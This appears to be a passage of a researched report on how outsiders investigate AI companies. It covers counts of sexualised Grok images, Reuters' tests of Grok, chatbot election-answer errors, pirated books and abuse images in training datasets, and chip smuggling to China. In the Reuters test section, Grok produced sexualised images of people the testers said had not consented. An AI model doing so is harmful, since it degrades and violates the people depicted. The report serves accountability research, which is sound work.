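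CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total includes images of any adult who asked for a picture of themselves in swimwear and of any invented person Grok drew from a text description. Other writers dropped these qualifications when they repeated the figures. International Business Times' *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* called the three million sexualised images "explicit". Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of a range as its minimum. It also assumes that all the images meet the legal definition, but whether a picture of a child in a bikini does so depends on the picture and the country.

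Two other counts help show how much the total depends on the definition. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, ran 525,000 images through one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, and reviewed a selection by hand. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed a single day of Grok's posts for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

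| Count | Period | What it included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |

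These results are closer than they seem. If 53% of Bouchaud's images showed people in minimal attire and 81% of those showed women, about 43% of all his images showed women in minimal attire, close to the 41% in the Times. The two sets of images overlapped on only one day, and the teams used different software. Nobody seriously disputes that Grok posted sexualised images of women by the million. It is less certain how many of the women were real and had not consented, because none of the totals measured this.

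### What xAI and regulators did

xAI did not challenge the numbers. When Fortune (2026) asked about Grok on 9 January, the company sent an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". Elon Musk had written on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users.

By 9 January X had restricted the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced "technological measures" to stop the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and applied them to subscribers as well, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online.

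AI Forensics sampled the account again and found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that fall seems to have come before X announced the second set of restrictions. AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had added safeguards. That is plausible, but the payment rule had also changed who could request images. Verified users made 22% of the images before the rule and virtually all of them afterwards.

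Several regulators acted before CCDH and the Times published the first estimates of the total on 22 January. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents on Grok. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed two days later. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Only later actions, such as the formal investigation that the Commission announced on 26 January, could have drawn on the estimates.

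The investigations have been slow. In October Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its case. When an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December, Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed new rules or had failed to enforce its existing ones. Enforcement is difficult partly because Grok is available in several places. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, covered Grok's posts on X but not Grok's own website and apps.

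### Testing Grok after the restrictions

The image counts covered only Grok's public account. To find out what Grok would produce in private, reporters had to make requests themselves. This raised an ethical problem, because a successful test produces a sexualised picture of someone. Reuters solved it by using its own staff. Nine reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They did not request full nudity or sex acts. The Independent published the results in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

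Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. The warnings were fictional, but Grok could not have detected that. One reporter described a colleague as a survivor of childhood abuse who did not consent, and received two images of him in a bikini.

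Reuters sent its findings to xAI, waited five days and tried again. This time Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. The rate had dropped from 82% to 67%, and Reuters said it could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the drop was random. Chance could explain the drop, because if each attempt is treated as independent, the 95% range for the change runs from a fall of about 32 points to a rise of about three. The second round is more valuable for showing that Grok still produced such images in most attempts after xAI had received the findings.

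The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This is good evidence that some current models could recognise such requests, although it doesn't explain why Grok failed to. Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases. The other times it didn't comply, it gave no answer, an error message or a picture of somebody else, any of which could have been a fault rather than a refusal.

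In a smaller test, a reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and found that Grok would still undress him for free in its app, on its website and through its chat window on X. He tested no photographs of women, so his results could not show whether the new restrictions protected only women, as Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggested they might. The Reuters test counts against that suggestion, because Grok put a woman in a purple bikini after the reporter had said that she had not given permission.

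### Asking chatbots how to vote

A test of factual answers needs a reliable answer key. A key for voting rules is hard to build, even though officials publish deadlines and identification requirements, because the rules vary between states and often between counties, and legislatures and courts keep changing them.

In November 2026 NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The testers asked about the logistics of voting in the midterm elections, and 14% of the answers they collected in October were wrong or outdated. The average hid large differences between products:

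| Product | Wrong or outdated answers, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude | About one in three |
| Copilot | About one in four |
| ChatGPT | About one in ten |
| All seven chatbots | 14% |

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, where some of its safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. If so, inactive safeguards don't explain much of Claude's error rate. Putting the same questions to both versions in the same week would show whether the interface made a difference. Microsoft did not dispute the method and said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

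The same argument had come up in early 2024, when a group of experts tested several models through their developer interfaces. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that a majority of the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 invented a service called "Vote by Text" for Californians, who cannot vote by text message. A Meta spokesperson replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and not what the public would use for such questions, according to the Las Vegas Sun. The testers acknowledged that developer and public interfaces do not always give the same answers, but pointed out that other companies build their services on the developer version.

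The difference between that 50% and the 14% of October 2026 doesn't show that chatbots had become more than three times as reliable, because the 2024 raters counted some evasive answers as inaccurate. One was Claude's description of fraud allegations in Georgia's 2020 election as "a complex political issue", when several official reviews had upheld the result. A test limited to dates and polling rules would produce few answers of that kind.

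Even within one study, the failure rate can depend on what counts as a failure. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. Other tests count answers that their cited sources do not support, which is a separate fault because a true statement can have a bad citation. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study commissioned by The New York Times that put this rate at 37% to 56% for Google's AI summaries, depending on the model. The questions in that study were general, not about elections.

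The choice of places to test also affects what the results can show. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, covers 2,400 answers, 400 from each of six models. ISD wrote prompts for ten states, which it chose partly because they had recently changed their election rules, faced lawsuits over them or had a history of disputes about running elections. A chatbot that relies on old information will do worst in these states. The design is therefore good for finding harmful errors but unsuitable for estimating how often the average American voter gets a wrong answer. If ISD divided the prompts evenly, each model answered only 40 per state, too few to rank the models within one state unless the differences were very large.

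### Frequency, cause and intent

The Grok counts could measure how often something happened in real use because Grok posted its output in public. For other chatbots, only the company has the users' conversations, so a failure rate measured by an outside tester applies only to the questions the tester chose. Shared conversations are a poor substitute. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, but it didn't say how it had selected them, so the figure can't be applied to Grok's users in general.

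Companies can also cut off access to public data. Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised images on the platform. Collecting the data without permission is legally risky. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate.

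Testers can learn something about causes by changing one thing at a time. If Grok accepts a request about a man's photograph but repeatedly refuses the same request about a woman's, the subject's apparent sex probably affects the result. But the tester can't tell whether the difference comes from the model's training, its instructions or a separate filter. Wording can affect a chatbot's answers more than a tester expects. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reported that models were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with candidates shifted over time.

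Outside tests are weakest at showing what a company intended. AI Forensics argued that because Grok followed simple requests without users having to trick it, "the system worked as intended" and xAI could not call the misuse unforeseeable. The claim about foreseeability is easier to defend, because xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025 and users were already asking Grok to undress people before the surge at the end of December. Intent is harder to establish because a missing safeguard may result from a decision, haste or a failed filter, and the images look the same in each case. To show what a company meant to allow, investigators need something like the internal Meta chatbot rules that Reuters obtained. They can at least rule out ignorance as an excuse for later failures by telling the company about a problem and testing again, as Reuters did with Grok.

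All these results go out of date quickly. The proportion of minimal-attire images on Grok's account fell by more than four-fifths within two weeks of AI Forensics' first sample, and Microsoft said it had changed Copilot's election answers by the time NPR reported the error rate. A useful report therefore gives the date, product, interface and exact prompts. Even then, the test may be impossible to repeat. Anyone can still recalculate ProPublica's error rates from its data, but once a company replaces a chatbot, outsiders can only rescore the answers the testers saved.

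## Searching training datasets for undeclared material

Large AI developers rarely publish their training data, and testing a chatbot seldom reveals what its developer trained it on. But several of them have used collections of text or images that anyone could download, and investigators have searched these for material the developers never mentioned.

The investigator first obtains a copy of the dataset and works out what it contains, usually by matching ISBNs or digital fingerprints against an outside catalogue. They then need evidence that a particular developer used the dataset, which may come from a research paper, published code, the company's reply to questions or a court file.

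### The books in Books3

In the summer of 2023 Alex Reisner, a writer and programmer, downloaded the Pile, a huge collection of text that the nonprofit EleutherAI had compiled for training language models. One part of it, Books3, came from a pirate site called Bibliotik. Each line of Books3 contained the full text of a book but didn't label the title or author. Reisner wrote one program to extract the ISBNs, the numbers that identify most published books, and another to look them up in an online database.

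The Atlantic's *Revealed* (2023) reported roughly 190,000 entries, of which Reisner had identified more than 170,000. The rest had no ISBN or were missing from the database. In September, The Atlantic's *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech* offered a searchable list drawn from a set of more than 191,000 books. Authors who did not find their books on the list could not be sure that the books were absent from Books3.

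The link between Books3 and particular models was unusually strong because Meta and Bloomberg had both cited the dataset in the papers that introduced LLaMA and BloombergGPT. Bloomberg confirmed this to Reisner and said it would leave Books3 out of future versions, while Meta declined to comment. But Meta mentioned neither Books3 nor the Pile in its paper on the next version of LLaMA, so nobody could use that paper to make the same connection. OpenAI had disclosed even less. It named a collection called "Books2" in its paper on GPT-3, and outsiders could only guess what it contained.

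### How a question about YouTube helped a lawsuit over books

The Pile also contained subtitles from YouTube. In July 2024, Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* matched them to 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels. The owners had since deleted more than 12,000 of the videos, but the text remained in the dataset.

Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce had described using the Pile in their own papers and posts. Salesforce told the reporters that it had built its model for "academic and research purposes", though it had released the model to the public in 2022. Anthropic's spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, confirmed that the company had used the Pile for its chatbot Claude. She said the subtitles were "a very small subset" of the dataset, and that YouTube's terms covered direct use of the platform, not use of the Pile.

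Martinez was answering a question about videos, but her answer also mattered to authors because the Pile included Books3. About five weeks later, three authors sued Anthropic. In *Class Action Complaint*, Bartz, Graeber and Johnson (2024) quoted her confirmation and cited "public reporting" to show that Books3 contained their books. They also cited a 2021 paper in which Anthropic described a dataset taken mostly from the Pile. But they acknowledged that they could not identify the contents of Anthropic's training data "with perfect accuracy", because only the company knew what the data contained.

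### What the court record added

The lawsuit gave the authors access to evidence that no reporter had. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) draws on internal messages and files to describe three sets of downloads. The two largest came from LibGen, a pirate library of books and research papers, and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), a copy of another such library. The authors' first complaint had named neither as a source of Anthropic's books.

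| Source | Copies Anthropic downloaded | How outsiders learned of it | Covered by the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 196,640, in early 2021 | Reporting on the Pile and Anthropic's reply; confirmed in court | No |
| LibGen | At least 5 million, in June 2021 | Court record | Yes, for eligible books |
| PiLiMi | At least 2 million, in July 2022 | Court record | Yes, for eligible books |

The settlement did not cover Books3 because its records were too poor. LibGen's catalogue lists each file's title, author, ISBN and hash. The hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, so an expert can use it to check that a downloaded file matches the catalogue without reading it. Anthropic's expert pointed to users' reports of errors in LibGen, about one for every 400 books. Books3 had less information about each book and more incomplete texts. Judge William Alsup therefore refused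 to let the Books3 authors sue as a group, but allowed a class action over LibGen and PiLiMi.

Reporting on Books3 helped the authors bring their lawsuit, but the settlement payments depended on downloads that the lawsuit uncovered. Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 20 July, covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before fees and costs. By April, copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals have been filed.

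The list has about 7% as many entries as the seven million files because many files were duplicates and the settlement excluded many other books. An eligible book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and its owner had to have registered the copyright in the United States by certain deadlines. Books that are not on the list may still have been downloaded.

### Downloading, training and breaking the law

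An author whose book appears on the settlement list can tell that Anthropic downloaded it, but not whether Anthropic trained Claude on it. Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025) explains that Anthropic kept a central library of "all the books in the world" and selected parts of it to train different models. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) blurred this distinction by reporting that Anthropic would pay authors after using pirated copies of their works to train Claude.

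The settlement doesn't show that the training was unlawful either. In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. He also ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent, general-purpose library. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), Alsup did not decide whether downloading from a pirate site could be fair use if the copies were for training. Anthropic settled before trial. Its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, called the ruling a landmark in favour of training on books, and the authors' lawyers called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery.

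Messages unsealed in a separate lawsuit showed that Meta employees had permission from "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg, to download and use LibGen. The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025) then quoted the messages and published a searchable index of LibGen's 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers. Reisner built the index from the library's catalogue, so he did not need to download the pirated works.

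The index is weaker evidence about any one book than the Books3 list was, because Reisner used a catalogue from January 2025, more than a year after Meta's download, and could not tell which parts Meta had used. The Authors Guild's *Meta’s Massive AI Training Book Heist* told authors that their books were on a list of pirated books "Used to Train AI", but said further down that it was unclear whether Meta had downloaded and used every book in LibGen. OpenAI had also used LibGen, according to documents from another case. The Decoder's *The Atlantic's new tool lets you check if your work was used* reported OpenAI's reply that the current versions of ChatGPT did not include LibGen material, which leaves open what earlier versions included.

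The Meta messages also show how easily a developer could defeat this kind of investigation. One employee discussed deleting every line that contained "ISBN" or a copyright notice, the lines that Reisner's program for Books3 depended on. Another recommended that Meta not publicly cite any training data that included LibGen, which would remove the kind of evidence that had connected Books3 to LLaMA. The messages do not establish that Meta took either step.

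Identifiers such as ISBNs now help define who can sue. In May 2026, the novelist Scott Turow and others filed another suit against Meta. NPR reported that the proposed class covered registered copyrights in books with an ISBN and in journal articles with equivalent identifiers. Meta replied that courts had "rightly found" that training on copyrighted material can be fair use.

### Finding abuse images without looking at them

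Investigators cannot simply open a dataset that may contain child sexual abuse material, because viewing or possessing such images is a crime in the United States, even for most researchers. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, faced this problem with LAION-5B. The German nonprofit LAION had compiled the dataset, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers downloaded the images to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

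Thiel began in September 2023, after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, he described the process:

1. His team chose links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit.
2. It sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched each image, computed a fingerprint and compared it with those of known abuse images. This kind of fingerprint reflects how an image looks, so a slightly altered copy can still match.
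3. The team sent the links that matched to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Staff there may legally view such images, and they confirmed the matches or ruled them out.
4. LAION-5B included a numerical description of each image's content. Starting from the confirmed cases, the team used these descriptions to find hundreds of thousands of similar entries and ran them through PhotoDNA too.
5. To look for images missing from the databases, the team ran a classifier made by the child-safety group Thorn in a temporary cloud environment. The Canadian centre checked the links with the highest scores.

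The team also compared the dataset with exact hashes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reported a total of 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so some developers may have downloaded images that he could no longer test. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

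### LAION's withdrawal and the dispute over scale

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford's official publication date. People at LAION had known of the risk since at least 2021, when its lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the group had tried to remove illegal material but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

Removing only the illegal links would have let anyone find the addresses of the abuse images by comparing the old list with the new one. LAION hid those links by also removing about 65 million other entries, which it selected using its explicitness ratings and a list of keywords. It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

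LAION (2024) says it removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and Thiel, including his 1,008. It called this number an upper bound that refuted claims of many thousands. The number may well be an upper bound on working links to images on those lists, but it can't be one for all the abuse images in the dataset, because exact hashes miss resized images and the lists don't include unreported ones. Thiel's higher guess is just as uncertain.

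LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or longer. The researchers had reported the links to child-protection groups, which could get the images taken offline. But only LAION could withdraw its own copies of the dataset, and it could have started earlier if the researchers had told it sooner.

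Thiel's results were harder to apply to particular models. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* stated as fact that Stable Diffusion and similar models had trained on the abuse images. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, replied that it had trained its models on a filtered subset, and that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version at issue. Google said it had used only an earlier LAION dataset, for a research model it never released.

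The images a model was trained on depend on which links still worked when the developer downloaded them and on any filters the developer applied. Thiel said that the first models used a broad selection of LAION-5B, including the images rated most explicit, where he found most of the abuse material. Those models were therefore probably trained on some of it, as Stanford claimed. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, was more cautious about the effect on their output, because a model can also produce such images by combining what it has learned about children and about adult pornography.

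Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a public download site the same week LAION released the cleaned dataset, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Neither step recalled the copies people had already downloaded or the models, probably thousands of them, that others had built from it.

### What investigators can still search

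Copies of the Pile still circulated on file-sharing services in 2024 after its official download site removed it. LAION still publishes datasets, and its *News & releases* lists one with 13 million hours of video. But these searches mostly expose organisations that publish their data. Thiel suspected that closed models had similar problems to varying degrees, and pointed out that he could examine LAION-5B only because its makers had been open about it.

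When a dataset is closed, outsiders can test the model instead. The complaint against Anthropic cites a study by Duarte and colleagues, who asked models to pick out a book's exact wording from among paraphrases. A model that does this well was probably trained on the passage, but the passage may have come from a review or a fan site, so the test can't show where the developer got the text.

Outsiders can get some help from the training-data summaries that the EU AI Act requires. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks providers to name the large public datasets they used and to list the web domains they scraped the most material from.

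Reisner would have learned from an accurate summary which companies used Books3, but he would still have needed to find out which books were in it. The summaries help much less with a private library like Anthropic's, because outsiders have no copy to search. They also depend on developers naming their sources, which at least one Meta employee had advised against. The Commission could at least take enforcement action over a false summary. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025, and nearly all the evidence in these cases comes from that earlier period.

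## Tracing restricted chips to Chinese developers

Nvidia supplies most of the chips that companies use to train large AI models, and the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rules in force in December 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and, since 19 November, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. They also need a licence to supply a data centre in any country if they know it will give companies headquartered in China more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

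Before November, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Evidence that a Chinese developer had used such chips therefore did not show that anyone had smuggled them. Some chips were also legal to buy, depending on the model and the date of sale. Nvidia designed two of its Hopper chips, the H800 and later the H20, to comply with earlier versions of the rules, and Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them.

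The US government has few people to trace these chips. It had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, which gives them little reason to find out where their chips end up.

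### Evidence on each side of the border

Smugglers usually buy through a company in a third country. The Information reported in 2024 that a company in eastern China had ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an e-mail address, and rented space in a local data centre so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips in place. The chips went to China some weeks later, so even an accurate inspection report on such a site could be out of date within a month.

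Buyers have to hide the chips' destination from Nvidia and US officials, but resellers inside China can advertise openly because Chinese law does not forbid the sale.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and Chinese government procurement records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in the trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The procurement records showed that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts with companies that lacked credentials.

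Such records are good evidence of particular deals because they include a date and a buyer or route. They are a poor guide to the total because smugglers relabel shipments as tea or toys, and private companies, unlike public universities, don't publish their purchases. C4ADS considers its own figures almost certainly too low.

Resellers' offers suggest far larger quantities but are much less reliable. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Grunewald and Fist estimate the total stock at around 100,000 H100s, apparently by applying those averages to every listing: (57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) = 98,400. But several sellers may have advertised the same stock, and Grunewald and Fist accept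 that some listings were probably fake or for counterfeits.

Many listings had photographs, but these are limited evidence because a dishonest seller can copy a picture of somebody else's server. A legible serial number would be more useful, but only Nvidia and its partners have the sales records to match it to a buyer.

Reporters can learn prices, order sizes and routes by interviewing traders. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them directly. But traders may exaggerate their stock to attract customers, so reporters also need contracts or delivery papers.

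### What prosecutors later supported

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules that April. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) reports that the newspaper used sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) adds that Chinese distributors began selling the B200, which is newer and more powerful than any Hopper chip, to data-centre suppliers in May. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of the total. Nvidia told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient, which may be true but does not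 contradict the reported sales.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder denies the charges.

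The case supports a central part of the Financial Times story. Prosecutors described diversions of B200s starting in April 2025, and the newspaper had repeatedly mentioned Super Micro's servers as popular on the black market. The case doesn't confirm the newspaper's $1 billion figure, because Epoch AI could not tell how many of the same chips appear in both accounts. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of the $2.5 billion in servers in China, although it also alleges that a front company sent on most of what it ordered for the defendants. US officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public, so the newspaper probably did not alert them.

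The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not checked, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Megaspeed told the Associated Press (2026) that it took its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously".

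Officials knew about Megaspeed before the press did. The US Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that their investigation had begun in 2024 and had included an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (CNA, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that same month, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (Evertiq, 2026). Reporters added that the inquiry had stalled, according to a New York Times account relayed in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The public would not have learned this from a statement that an investigation existed.

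### Estimating the total

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 restricted chips into China in 2024, but that the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They presented this as an extrapolation from known cases, not a count. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown quantity and collects the results. For small resellers, the calculation is:

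chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor per month × 12

The estimate assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The lowest values give about 7,800 chips a year and the highest give 1.8 million. Using the geometric mean of each range (the square root of the product of the low and high values) gives roughly 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, or about 118,000 chips a year, close to the published median.

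Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sales volume. The highest estimate for the number of vendors is four times the lowest, while the highest estimate for monthly sales per vendor is almost 60 times the lowest. Grunewald and Fist collected press reports that suggested an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 vendors would have sold only 14,000 chips. They allowed for much more because reporters had described single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because the largest smugglers may have avoided reporters. Both reasons are sensible, but the figure of 140,000 depends more on this judgment than on anything the researchers could count.

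They also considered a second route, in which cloud companies in Southeast Asia act as fronts. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. This route could add between 4,000 and 990,000 chips. They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the small resellers, a 20% chance that they used both routes and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

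In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Half of its method starts from public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations about Super Micro and Megaspeed make up roughly 90% of that total, so a mistake about either company would change it considerably. Epoch then has to guess what share of smuggling has been detected. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million. Epoch drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud for its middle value of 25%, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

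A third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, came to 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates do not independently confirm one another, because ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure into 2025, and Epoch took the 2024 vendor and sales ranges in the other half of its model from CNAS. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

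### DeepSeek's $6 million and its 50,000 chips

In January 2025, two claims about the Chinese developer DeepSeek spread worldwide: that it had trained a model to rival OpenAI's best for about $6 million, and that it secretly had 50,000 restricted chips. Both could be true, since the two figures measure different things, but many readers took the second as proof that the first was a lie.

DeepSeek's own technical report on V3, the model on which it built its better-known R1, gave a training cost of $5.6 million. Epoch AI reconstructed most of that figure. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips and needed 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens (pieces of text), or about 180,000 chip-hours. Processing 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 2.66 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.3 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Later training steps account for the rest.

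The training cost DeepSeek reported for V3 is what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training run, which lasted about 55 days. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the hardware. It also leaves out the extra training that turned V3 into R1, although many news stories gave it as the cost of R1.

The chip count came from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, but warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". They estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were presumably H20s, which Chinese companies could still buy legally at the time. On this breakdown, only the H100s, about a fifth of the total, had always needed a licence for sale to China.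 Patel and colleagues attributed the size of the fleet mainly to export rules being slow to change, not to smuggling.

DeepSeek also shared these chips with its founder, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and High-Flyer used some of them for trading. A company with 50,000 chips can train one model on 2,048 of them, about 4% of the total.

SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, that covers 60,000 chips, apparently including 10,000 older ones that High-Flyer had bought in 2021. That is about $27,000 per chip, so buying the 2,048 that trained V3 would have cost roughly $55 million, ten times the rental figure. Both prices are valid, but readers need to know which one a headline is using.

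Grunewald and Fist quote DeepSeek's founder as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The remark suggests that he wanted more chips than he could get, but it doesn't show how many he had or how he got them.

SemiAnalysis did not explain in the public part of its article how it had counted the chips, and referred readers to a model it sells. Patel had posted nearly the same number on X in November 2024, before V3 came out. Other outlets then repeated the estimate with less caution. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* described "a fleet of 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs", and TechSpot gave the same total with its breakdown. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* was the least cautious. Its headline put training costs "in the billions not millions", which treats the price of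 a whole fleet as the cost of one model.

All three outlets credited SemiAnalysis for the figure, so together they provided only one source. The training cost also came from a single source, DeepSeek. Anyone can repeat Epoch's arithmetic, but the chip-hours come from DeepSeek's own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect.

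## Pressure on sources, investigators and news organisations

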